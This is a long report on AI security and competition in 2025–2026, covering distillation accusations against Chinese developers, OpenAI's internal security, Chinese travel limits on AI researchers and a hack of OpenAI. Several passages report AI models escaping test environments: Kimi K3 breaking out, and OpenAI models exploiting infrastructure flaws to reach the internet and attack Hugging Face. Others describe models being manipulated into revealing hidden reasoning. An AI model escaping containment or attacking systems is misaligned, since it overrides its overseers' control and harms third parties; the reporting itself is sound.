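DeepSeek's V4 paper covers the model's methods in great detail but has no section on safety, nearly the opposite of OpenAI's approach with GPT-4, when it published a long system card and withheld the methods. Unusually, DeepSeek did discuss safety in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that jailbreaks reduced it. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without a technical report or a model card, so customers initially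 learned little about the model's methods or risks.

Some Chinese developers took precautions in 2026 that they could have described in a system card. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Tencent and Moonshot made their newest models less able to attack computers. Alibaba also strengthened the security measures in Qwen4-Max, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no method could eliminate the risk.

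Some information about the models' risks has come from outsiders instead. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 could break out of a test environment. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

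## 2025–2026: Copying accusations and OpenAI's internal clampdown

DeepSeek published R1's weights and training method in January 2025 but said much less about where the training data came from. Within ten days, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using answers from OpenAI's models. By late 2026, the dispute over this kind of copying involved seven Chinese developers and two governments.

### How one model learns from another

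Suppose a developer asks another company's model what a $100 coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. That model, called the teacher, outputs its working: the cut leaves $80, and 20% of $80 is $16, so the coat now costs $96. The developer's own model, called the student, would have output $100.

The developer now trains the student on the teacher's reply, one token at a time. At each step the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. If the student gave "96" a probability of 5%, the penalty is 3.0, and it falls to 0.5 once the probability reaches 60%. After many thousands of varied examples, the student tends to work through the steps on problems it has never seen.

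The developer can buy these examples like any other customer, without a break-in. At the price Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5 in late 2026, 100,000 questions of 100 tokens each, with 1,000-token answers, would cost $2,040. Egress control doesn't help the teacher's owner, because the answers are the product it sells.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, says distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

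Distillation works the same way whether or not the teacher model's owner agrees to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to found, therefore distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A customer who ignores this restriction commits a breach of contract rather than a computer intrusion.

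### What OpenAI alleged about R1

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it declined to show the evidence. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people they thought were linked to DeepSeek extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. Neither company published records that outsiders could check.

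DeepSeek had still not commented when The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* appeared that July. In September, *Nature* published the R1 paper alongside an exchange with referees in which DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They said the model R1 was built on had trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, so it might have learned from them indirectly.

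The accusation that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs is hard to disprove. OpenAI can see from its logs who asked its models questions, and how many, but not what they did with the answers. Only DeepSeek has R1's full training data. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from conversations that people posted online. Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and noted that a DeepSeek paper described using external data. But external data can come from many places, so that description is weak evidence that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs.

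OpenAI was hiding most of o1's reasoning from its customers, which favours DeepSeek's account. R1's most striking ability was reasoning at length in writing, and DeepSeek couldn't simply have bought o1's full reasoning to copy, although o1's final answers might still have helped.

### The accusations become more specific

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China. According to the Taipei Times (2026), it alleged that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and had adopted new ways of hiding this. OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News. The memo went further than the 2025 accusation by describing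 what particular people had done, but readers still had to trust OpenAI's records.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for just over 150,000, or about 1%. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other firms' observations, and had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

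Google reported similar attempts against Gemini that month, as Just Security notes. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
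| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models and probably to harvest the conversations. The counts do not measure how much each company's models learned. Zhipu, for example, reportedly used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

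OpenAI added its own accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI recorded 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users and placed people associated with Moonshot at the centre of the campaign. OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how many attempts succeeded, and it wasn't sure that a single group was responsible.

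Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the company credited changes to the model's architecture.

The evidence for large-scale copying is much stronger than it was in January 2025. Two competing companies have described similar campaigns by people connected to Moonshot, and independent researchers showed that both companies' products had the weakness the companies describe. But the companies share information about these campaigns, so their reports aren't fully independent, and nobody outside the companies has examined the logs that link user accounts to developers. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It has long supported American export controls on chips, and its February post argued that distillation undermines them.

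### Customers' requests and the Chinese inquiry

In its September report, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown those customers Claude's replies, and kept exchanges for training. Programmers who thought they were using a DeepSeek model might have been sending their employers' code to an American company.

Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests relayed by Moonshot in ten days. It said that requests sent through Moonshot or the other company exposed surveillance footage from Chengdu, login details for a Russian government database and a Chinese technology company's plans for an AI programme. It also accused Xiaomi of replaying customers' conversations through Claude, but not of showing customers Claude's replies.

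On 22 September 2026, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed people, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. According to The Standard's summary of that report, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, officials visited the companies' offices and questioned senior executives and staff because they feared that sensitive military, police and corporate information had reached the United States.

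*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator summoned all seven developers but concentrated on these two. Alibaba, with by far the largest count, was not the focus. That makes sense if the regulator was worried about data leaving China rather than Claude's answers coming in. At the time of the report, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. If The Information's sources are right, the inquiry shows that Beijing took Anthropic's allegation seriously, but it doesn't confirm the allegation.

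### What Washington did

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing China and other foreign actors of running distillation campaigns. He argued that copied models could appear to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. NDTV reports that OpenAI had argued to Congress that safeguards often disappear when one developer copies another's model.

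American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. That month Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. By mid-October the government had put no company on the list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

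A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It limits the computing power available for training, including training on copied answers, but doesn't make collecting the answers illegal.

The companies' own defences may have had more effect. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because those defences had improved, according to one unnamed person who knew about the project, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai did not immediately respond. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that answers from American models mattered to Z.ai.

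People still disagree about how much of China's overall progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. DeepSeek's published methods support the second view, since nobody could have obtained V4's design for handling long inputs by asking Claude questions.

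### "You trained on other people's work"

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) called OpenAI's anger at DeepSeek ironic for this reason. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Fortune (2026), in an article on Anthropic's February accusations, asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

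The reply is a strong argument against the idea that a company naturally owns whatever others can learn from its model. American copyright law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. OpenAI's claim to its models' answers therefore rests largely on its terms of service, and many of the websites that AI companies scraped also had terms of service.

It works less well against the rest of the accusation. If developers used stolen credit cards and other companies' login keys, as Anthropic alleges, or if they passed on customers' confidential messages, they harmed people who had no part in the argument about training data. But the evidence of fraud concerns 2026, and OpenAI had shown none when it first complained about R1.

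### Tenting and fingerprint scanners

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its internal security. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the effort accelerated after DeepSeek released R1.

Of these changes, "information tenting", OpenAI's form of compartmentalization, affected researchers most. While the company was developing o1 in 2024, under the code name Strawberry, employees who knew about the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance. Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," said one person, who added that OpenAI later became better at giving people access to only the projects they needed.

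The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI kept some systems off outside networks and blocked unapproved internet connections from others. The company checked fingerprints at the doors of sensitive areas, vetted staff more closely and strengthened security at its data centres.

| Measure | Main threats it addresses |
|---|---|
| Tenting | Leaks by employees, including those who leave; intruders using an ordinary employee's account |
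| Systems kept offline | Hackers trying to reach weights or code from outside |
| Internet connections denied by default | Intruders or insiders sending files out |
| Fingerprint checks | People entering with a borrowed or stolen badge |
| Staff vetting | Spies and others who may misuse their access |

None of these measures would have prevented the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because a customer can collect answers through the API without entering the building or logging in to an employee's account. If R1 did prompt OpenAI to hurry, it was probably because it showed how quickly a competitor could catch up.

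The Decoder reports that OpenAI denied that any one incident had prompted the changes and described them as part of a broader investment in security. The dates partly support this account, since OpenAI was tenting o1 months before R1 existed and brought in Paul Nakasone and Dane Stuckey, both with security backgrounds, in 2024. The dates are also consistent with the sources' claim that R1 sped up the changes.

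Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, points to two other possible reasons, OpenAI's new $200 million contract with the US defence department and Meta's attempts to hire OpenAI's researchers with very large offers. Meta's hiring came too late to explain the tenting of o1, but it would have been a good reason to continue the practice.

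In an earlier security statement for its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models and intellectual property. The statement mentions insider threats and physical security but not tenting or fingerprints, so those details still depend on the newspaper's sources. Reports in 2026 of lax controls suggest that OpenAI applied the new rules unevenly.

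### What does hinder distillation

The most direct defence against copying is to withhold a reasoning model's trace, the written working in which it tries approaches, finds mistakes and starts again. The trace is the part of the output that teaches a student model most. The student can learn from it how to check its own work, whereas it can learn only one fact from a bare answer such as "$96".

When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the model's thinking. Anthropic also summarizes its newer models' reasoning, to make copied transcripts less useful. The drawback for users is that a summary can leave out the step where the model went wrong.

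Both companies encrypt the reasoning trace, but in 2026 researchers manipulated the companies' models into revealing it without breaking the encryption. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer repeat the attack after all three acknowledged the report, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic has since made it harder for new API accounts to alter a conversation in ways that expose the reasoning.

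Companies can also refuse to serve certain customers. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Resellers get around such bans with accounts that appear to belong to people in permitted countries. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also says that when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to others.

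Limits on each account don't help much against networks of this size. Moonshot allegedly relayed 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six a day from each account, and an ordinary programmer might send more in a morning. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or hundreds of customers sending the same kind of question.

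Identity checks make each new account more expensive to create. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Anthropic can demand verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from a banned country, and it closes accounts that fail. Resellers can still get around these checks by paying real people to register.

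These checks also put off honest customers. A student who wants to try an idea may not bother if she first has to photograph her passport. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

### gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, less than a month after the Financial Times described the clampdown, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The two models have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and both use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

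To test what people might do after removing the safeguards, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber misuse. It reported that even this version stayed below the "High" level of danger in its safety policy. This is more relevant than testing only the model as released, since anyone can alter a downloaded copy. The company published the architecture and its safety test results, but not the training data or the full training method.

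The release didn't require OpenAI to relax its internal security. The company also kept its best model for paying customers, launching GPT-5 two days later with closed weights. Meta and xAI have made similar choices about which models to release openly.

More unusually, OpenAI left gpt-oss's reasoning traces fully visible, although it warned developers not to show them to users unfiltered. A competitor can run the model on its own computers, generate as many traces as its budget allows and train another model on them with OpenAI's permission, although gpt-oss is weaker than the models OpenAI sells.

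## 2025–2026: Limits on where AI researchers may travel

OpenAI's tenting limits what researchers can learn at work but doesn't protect what they already know. In early 2025, newspapers began reporting that Chinese officials were restricting travel by people with valuable knowledge of AI.

These limits vary greatly in strength. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese developer wants to attend a conference in Vancouver. If an official advises her not to go, she can still choose to go. If she has a duty to report trips, she must tell the authorities about this one but doesn't need their approval. If her employer holds her passport, she has to ask for it back. Under a prior-approval rule, she needs official permission before she leaves. Under an exit ban, border officers will stop her even if she has a visa and her employer's approval.

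China has published its rules on exit bans, but most of what outsiders know about the other limits comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and other news organizations. The Financial Times reported the best-known exit bans on AI executives.

| First reported | Limit | Evidence | Who imposed it | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Wall Street Journal, unnamed people | Chinese officials | How many people received it |
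| March 2025 | Surrendered passports at DeepSeek | Unnamed insiders | The company or the state | Who gave the order, and how many staff it covered |
| March 2026 | Exit bans on Manus's co-founders | Financial Times | Chinese authorities | The legal ground |
| May 2026 | Duty to report trips, already in force for some engineers | Bloomberg, unnamed people | Chinese authorities | When it began |
| May 2026 | Prior approval for some people at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies | Bloomberg, unnamed people | Government agencies | Which jobs it covers |
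| September 2026 | Prior approval for some of their spouses and children | Bloomberg, unnamed people | Government agencies | Whether it covers every listed person's family |

### Advice and surrendered passports

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, according to the Taipei Times (2025). They also feared that the United States might have executives detained and use them as bargaining chips. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive at the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Washington's request in 2018.

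The restriction fell short of an official ban. GZERO Media (2025) describes it as a series of warnings from officials in technology centres including Beijing and Shanghai. But people who travelled anyway had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. The Decoder adds that executives were also supposed to visit America's allies only when necessary. That fits the fear of arrest, since a US ally had arrested Meng.

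The report about passports at DeepSeek came about two weeks later. The company had only about 130 employees, so even a rule for everyone who worked on its models would have affected few people. Who gave the order matters because an employee could escape a company rule by resigning, but resigning would not help her if the state wanted her to stay. The *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), reproduced by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, bars citizens from leaving the country without a valid travel document, so she could not go abroad in the meantime without her passport.

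There is only weak evidence that DeepSeek's practice of collecting researchers' passports spread to other private companies. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* claimed that researchers at more companies were handing in their passports, and attributed this to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's article mentions passports only at state-owned enterprises, which have long held those of senior executives. For private AI companies, it describes a requirement to get approval for travel.

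### The Manus founders

Chinese authorities barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. One was its chief executive, according to CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises exporters on trade controls. At the time, the authorities were investigating Meta's $2 billion agreement to buy Manus, which had started in China and moved to Singapore.

In April 2026 officials demanded that Meta unwind the purchase (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The exit bans had probably given them leverage. A government can do little about a company's knowledge once the company and everyone who built its product are abroad, but an exit ban can keep the founders in the country while officials decide what to do about a sale.

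Beijing then restricted American investment as well as travel. Late that month, according to The Next Web, China's planning agency and other departments told Moonshot, ByteDance and another developer, StepFun, to refuse American capital in new funding rounds unless they had clearance.

### Permission for each trip

The prior-approval rule reached further than the Manus bans because it covered people who were not under investigation. Government agencies had begun telling founders, researchers and executives that they needed permission to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose people by how important they thought each one was to the country, not just by rank or employer.

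China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, but extending them to private firms was unusual. Bloomberg's sources said the policy wasn't necessarily connected to Manus. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval under the rule, even for short trips. Business Standard carried the article as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Two of the sources said that departments had already notified several people. Officials planned to add more names over time, and the ministry again did not respond.

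The sources gave no separate reason for including relatives. It may be that executives are more likely to return from conferences abroad if their families are still in China. The limits also restrict relatives who may know nothing about AI.

The May and September reports are consistent with each other and contain specific details, such as how officials select people. But both come from the same news organization, which did not say how many sources it had, and no official has confirmed either report. Some approval rule probably exists, but its scope is unknown.

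### What the September 2026 regulation allows

On 31 July 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a regulation on leaving and entering the country. It took effect on 15 September. Xinhua, the state news agency, printed all 19 articles, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the first seven in English. Article 4 lists three grounds on which officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving.

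| Ground | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
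| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No fixed term |

The last ground matters most to AI researchers. Officials told Xinhua that some people had left China improperly and then transferred technology abroad illegally. On the justice ministry's website, Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor in Beijing, called the provision necessary and urgent, according to *大陸祭出入境新規 加嚴管制 915上路*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN.

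Specialists disagree about whether someone has to break a rule before officials can use this ground. CISTEC thinks Article 4 gives a clear basis for stopping people who might threaten national security, whether or not they have violated export controls. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, think officials need both a violation and a possible danger, and cannot stop people merely because of their job or employer.

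Song and Guan's reading is the better one because the text joins the two conditions. In practice the difference may be small. Under Article 12(5) of the older exit and entry law, in force since 2013, a State Council department can stop a citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests, and that clause does not mention a violation. Officials therefore didn't need the new regulation to keep the Manus founders in China, and a narrow reading of Article 4 wouldn't protect future founders either.

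The technology rules are also easy to break by accident. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, a portable device or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They recommend doing this before sensitive staff travel, setting out what each person may discuss, and keeping a record. They single out researchers in AI and some other fields, and cases where a core team moves abroad or joins a foreign competitor.

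In October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed licensing exports of advanced models, which would make violations more likely. If the proposal becomes law, an engineer might need a licence to discuss a covered model's unpublished training method with a foreign colleague, and could face an exit ban for doing so without one. She could still explain anything DeepSeek had already published in a paper, since the draft exempts public technology.

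Immigration officials can also refuse to let travellers leave if they make a false statement. Article 3 lets officials question travellers about their reasons for going and demand documents and electronic data. For example, they can stop a researcher who says she is going on holiday if her messages show that she has a job interview. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy.

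### Notice and appeal

Under Article 6, the department that imposes an exit ban must tell the person in writing what she allegedly did, the reason for the ban, its legal basis, and how to challenge it. The department may withhold all of this if disclosure could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A dispute over AI secrets could easily fall under this exception, so AI researchers may be the least likely to get an explanation. Some could learn about the ban only at the airport.

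The regulation doesn't name a body to hear appeals or set a deadline. The older law has a clause on official review, but it covers measures such as detaining and deporting foreigners, not exit bans on Chinese citizens. A Chinese researcher would presumably have to use the general procedures for challenging government decisions, which would be difficult without knowing the reasons for the ban.

Article 65 of the older law requires officials to lift a ban once its grounds no longer apply. Some bans also seem to need regular renewal. A 2019 notice to courts in Shandong province limited most entries in the border-control system to three months at a time, and those for suspects in serious national-security crimes to a year. The notice was issued before technology violations became a ground for a ban, so it is uncertain whether such limits apply to those bans. If they do, a ban without a fixed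 term could lapse, though officials could also keep renewing it.

Chinese officials rejected claims that the country was closing its borders. At a press conference on 10 September, they said ordinary tourism, family visits and study abroad would continue as before, according to HK01's *中國9月15日出入境新規引關注 官方澄清非閉關鎖國*. They also promised that travellers whom officials try to dissuade from visiting dangerous places would get written reasons and a chance to complain, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat someone accused of taking technology abroad.

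### Written law and unpublished lists

The regulation and the prior-approval rule are separate, though both arrived in the same year and press reports often discuss them together. Song and Guan point out that the regulation did not create a new system of exit approvals. Under the prior-approval rule, a listed engineer at Alibaba needs permission to leave even if she has never broken a rule. Unlisted engineers can leave without permission unless officials have a legal ground to stop them. The regulation also does not require a listed executive's children to ask permission before going on holiday.

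People have more protection under the regulation, as written, than under the list. The regulation specifies the grounds for restricting travel, the departments that decide and what they must tell the person, though with a large exception. Bloomberg's sources described how officials choose people for the list, but no public document explains how an engineer can get off it, how soon officials must answer her request or what she can do if they refuse.

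Publishing a rule can also make a practice harder to resist. UDN reported in *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門* that Chinese authorities had long used border controls without explaining them, and that critics online complained the new regulation would let the authorities call the same conduct lawful. RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, relayed a similar but less critical point from the Financial Times, that officials had previously imposed many such limits administratively and now had a separate legal basis for them.

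The written and unwritten rules probably support each other. If a listed researcher was refused permission to travel but went to the airport anyway, border officers would need a formal decision to stop her. A State Council department could issue one under Article 12(5) by declaring that her departure might harm national interests. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China used its "wide remit" only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

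### Would the limits protect anything?

The best argument for the limits is that Chinese developers cannot match what American ones pay. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that American companies were offering "sport star salaries" of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that he was not surprised China wanted to keep its people. Researchers who move also take with them experience that DeepSeek's published methods do not provide.

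The limits are weaker as a defence against leaks. Asia Times (2026) describes the regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from passing on know-how, but an engineer who wants to sell a secret can send it without leaving China. A travel limit mainly prevents face-to-face leaks, such as when an engineer reveals too much to a stranger at a conference. These leaks are hard to detect because conversations usually aren't recorded. The limit also protects executives from arrest abroad, which computer security cannot do.

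The travel limits can hurt recruitment. Since officials list people for being important, an engineer who hopes to work abroad has a reason to leave before she becomes important, a possibility Bloomberg raised in May. A Chinese researcher already in California has a similar reason to stay there, because if she goes home and does well, she may not be able to leave again. Walsh said China had done a "very good job" of attracting such people back, but that their returns might now be "one way journeys". Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, had told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao earlier that month that incentives work better than coercion for keeping talent.

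China also loses what its researchers would have learned abroad. Since the leading American companies no longer publish how they build their best models, conversation is one of the few legal ways to pick up hints. Travel limits may stop more secrets from reaching China than from leaving it.

People made these predictions when the main rules were only months old. The Next Web cites a Stanford University finding that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but it does not give a separate figure for Chinese researchers, and the period begins long before the reported limits. The finding therefore does not establish that there was little emigration left to prevent. A better test would compare how many promising Chinese graduates took jobs abroad before and after May 2026.

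Travel limits get harder to enforce as the list grows. Officials can easily track a few dozen founders, but several thousand researchers would keep requesting permission to travel for conferences, holidays and funerals. Refusing most requests would give people a strong reason to leave early, while approving most of them would do little more than let the state know who is going where.

### What American employers can do

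American developers have less power over their employees' travel than the Chinese state has over its citizens'. They can forbid staff to take work laptops abroad, require them to report foreign trips and dismiss them for breaking these rules, but they cannot have an engineer stopped at the airport because of what she knows.

RAND includes travel rules in the upper levels of its scale for protecting methods. None of the measures that the Financial Times reported at OpenAI in July 2025 restricted employees' travel. OpenAI may have travel rules that the newspaper's sources didn't mention, since a company has little reason to publicize them.

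Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows how an employer's travel rule could fail. Prosecutors say a colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China, so a rule requiring employees to report trips would have revealed his travel only if he had obeyed it or Google had checked his movements some other way. Chinese officials can stop someone from travelling before any theft occurs, whereas American authorities could prosecute Ding only after he had copied the files. However, the Chinese approach also restricts many people who would never steal anything.

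## 2026: Intrusions, a listening device and dismissals at OpenAI

By July 2025, OpenAI had apparently become strict about which files and rooms its engineers could open. The Financial Times described tenting (limiting project information to approved staff), fingerprint checks and systems kept off outside networks. Sixteen months later, Reuters reported that many employees could read about projects unrelated to their work. Between the two reports, outside researchers gained access to OpenAI's code, its own models broke out of a test, and the FBI arrested one of its engineers.

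### What staff could read

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", according to the Reuters article that NDTV carried in November 2026. A monorepo lets an engineer who changes shared software see everything that depends on it, but it also lets her read a great deal that she doesn't need.

Three people told Reuters that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools for their own work, and that the company did not always check the modified versions for security flaws. These tools included sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to contain whatever runs inside them, which researchers use to test new models.

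| What people told Reuters | OpenAI's answer | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the monorepo could see details of many projects, some of them sensitive | Much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls | Yes, if "sensitive" covers more than "most sensitive" |
| A determined intruder could find crucial research notes on Slack and GitHub | It has restricted access to sensitive work | Yes, if the complaint describes the period before the restrictions |
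| It did not regularly review the security of internal tools | It now does | Yes |

The monorepo is also compatible with tenting. OpenAI tented o1 during development and could have tented a few later projects while leaving the rest of its code open to most engineers.

Accounts differ on what the monorepo contained. OpenAI told Reuters that it held neither model weights nor critical details of the models. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* recounts that people familiar with the company's systems told the Wall Street Journal it held the algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient. They also thought the weights were stored elsewhere. The two accounts may be compatible, because a technique that makes training 10% cheaper might be well worth stealing without being a "critical detail" of any one model. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI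 was protecting its weights much better than its algorithmic methods.

### In through the discussion forum

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They used Anthropic's Claude to write code that exploited a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public forum. They found sign-in tokens, strings of characters that identify a user, on the forum's server. OpenAI's systems accepted the same tokens for ChatGPT, and the researchers could reach the monorepo through one employee's account.

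To prove it, they proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, adding their team's name. Hacktron said it stopped there and did not read or download private source code, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. OpenAI revoked the tokens and restricted what forum sign-ins could access.

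The researchers got in through a flaw in the web forum, a route that fingerprint scanners do not protect. The employee's permissions then determined how far they could go. If that account had given access to only one project's code, a hacker who stole it could have taken only that code.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote to Hacktron that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to messages seen by the New York Times. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September another group of researchers reported a flaw that could expose a user's ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. One of them, Patrick Wardle, said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

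### Warnings about the tests

Months before the July incident at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had also warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times saw the messages. According to the employees, OpenAI then added no precautions.

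The models later escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its summary of the incident that they had exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. A year earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI blocked unapproved internet connections from some of its systems. Either the block did not cover these tests or the models found a way around it. Unreviewed changes to sandboxes could create such an opening, but Reuters did not trace the escape to any particular change.

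The emails are good evidence that executives knew of the concern and put the schedule first. It is less clear from them that acting on the concern would have prevented the attack, because closer monitoring might have caught the models sooner without fixing the vulnerability they used. OpenAI told the Times that employees have internal channels for raising such concerns.

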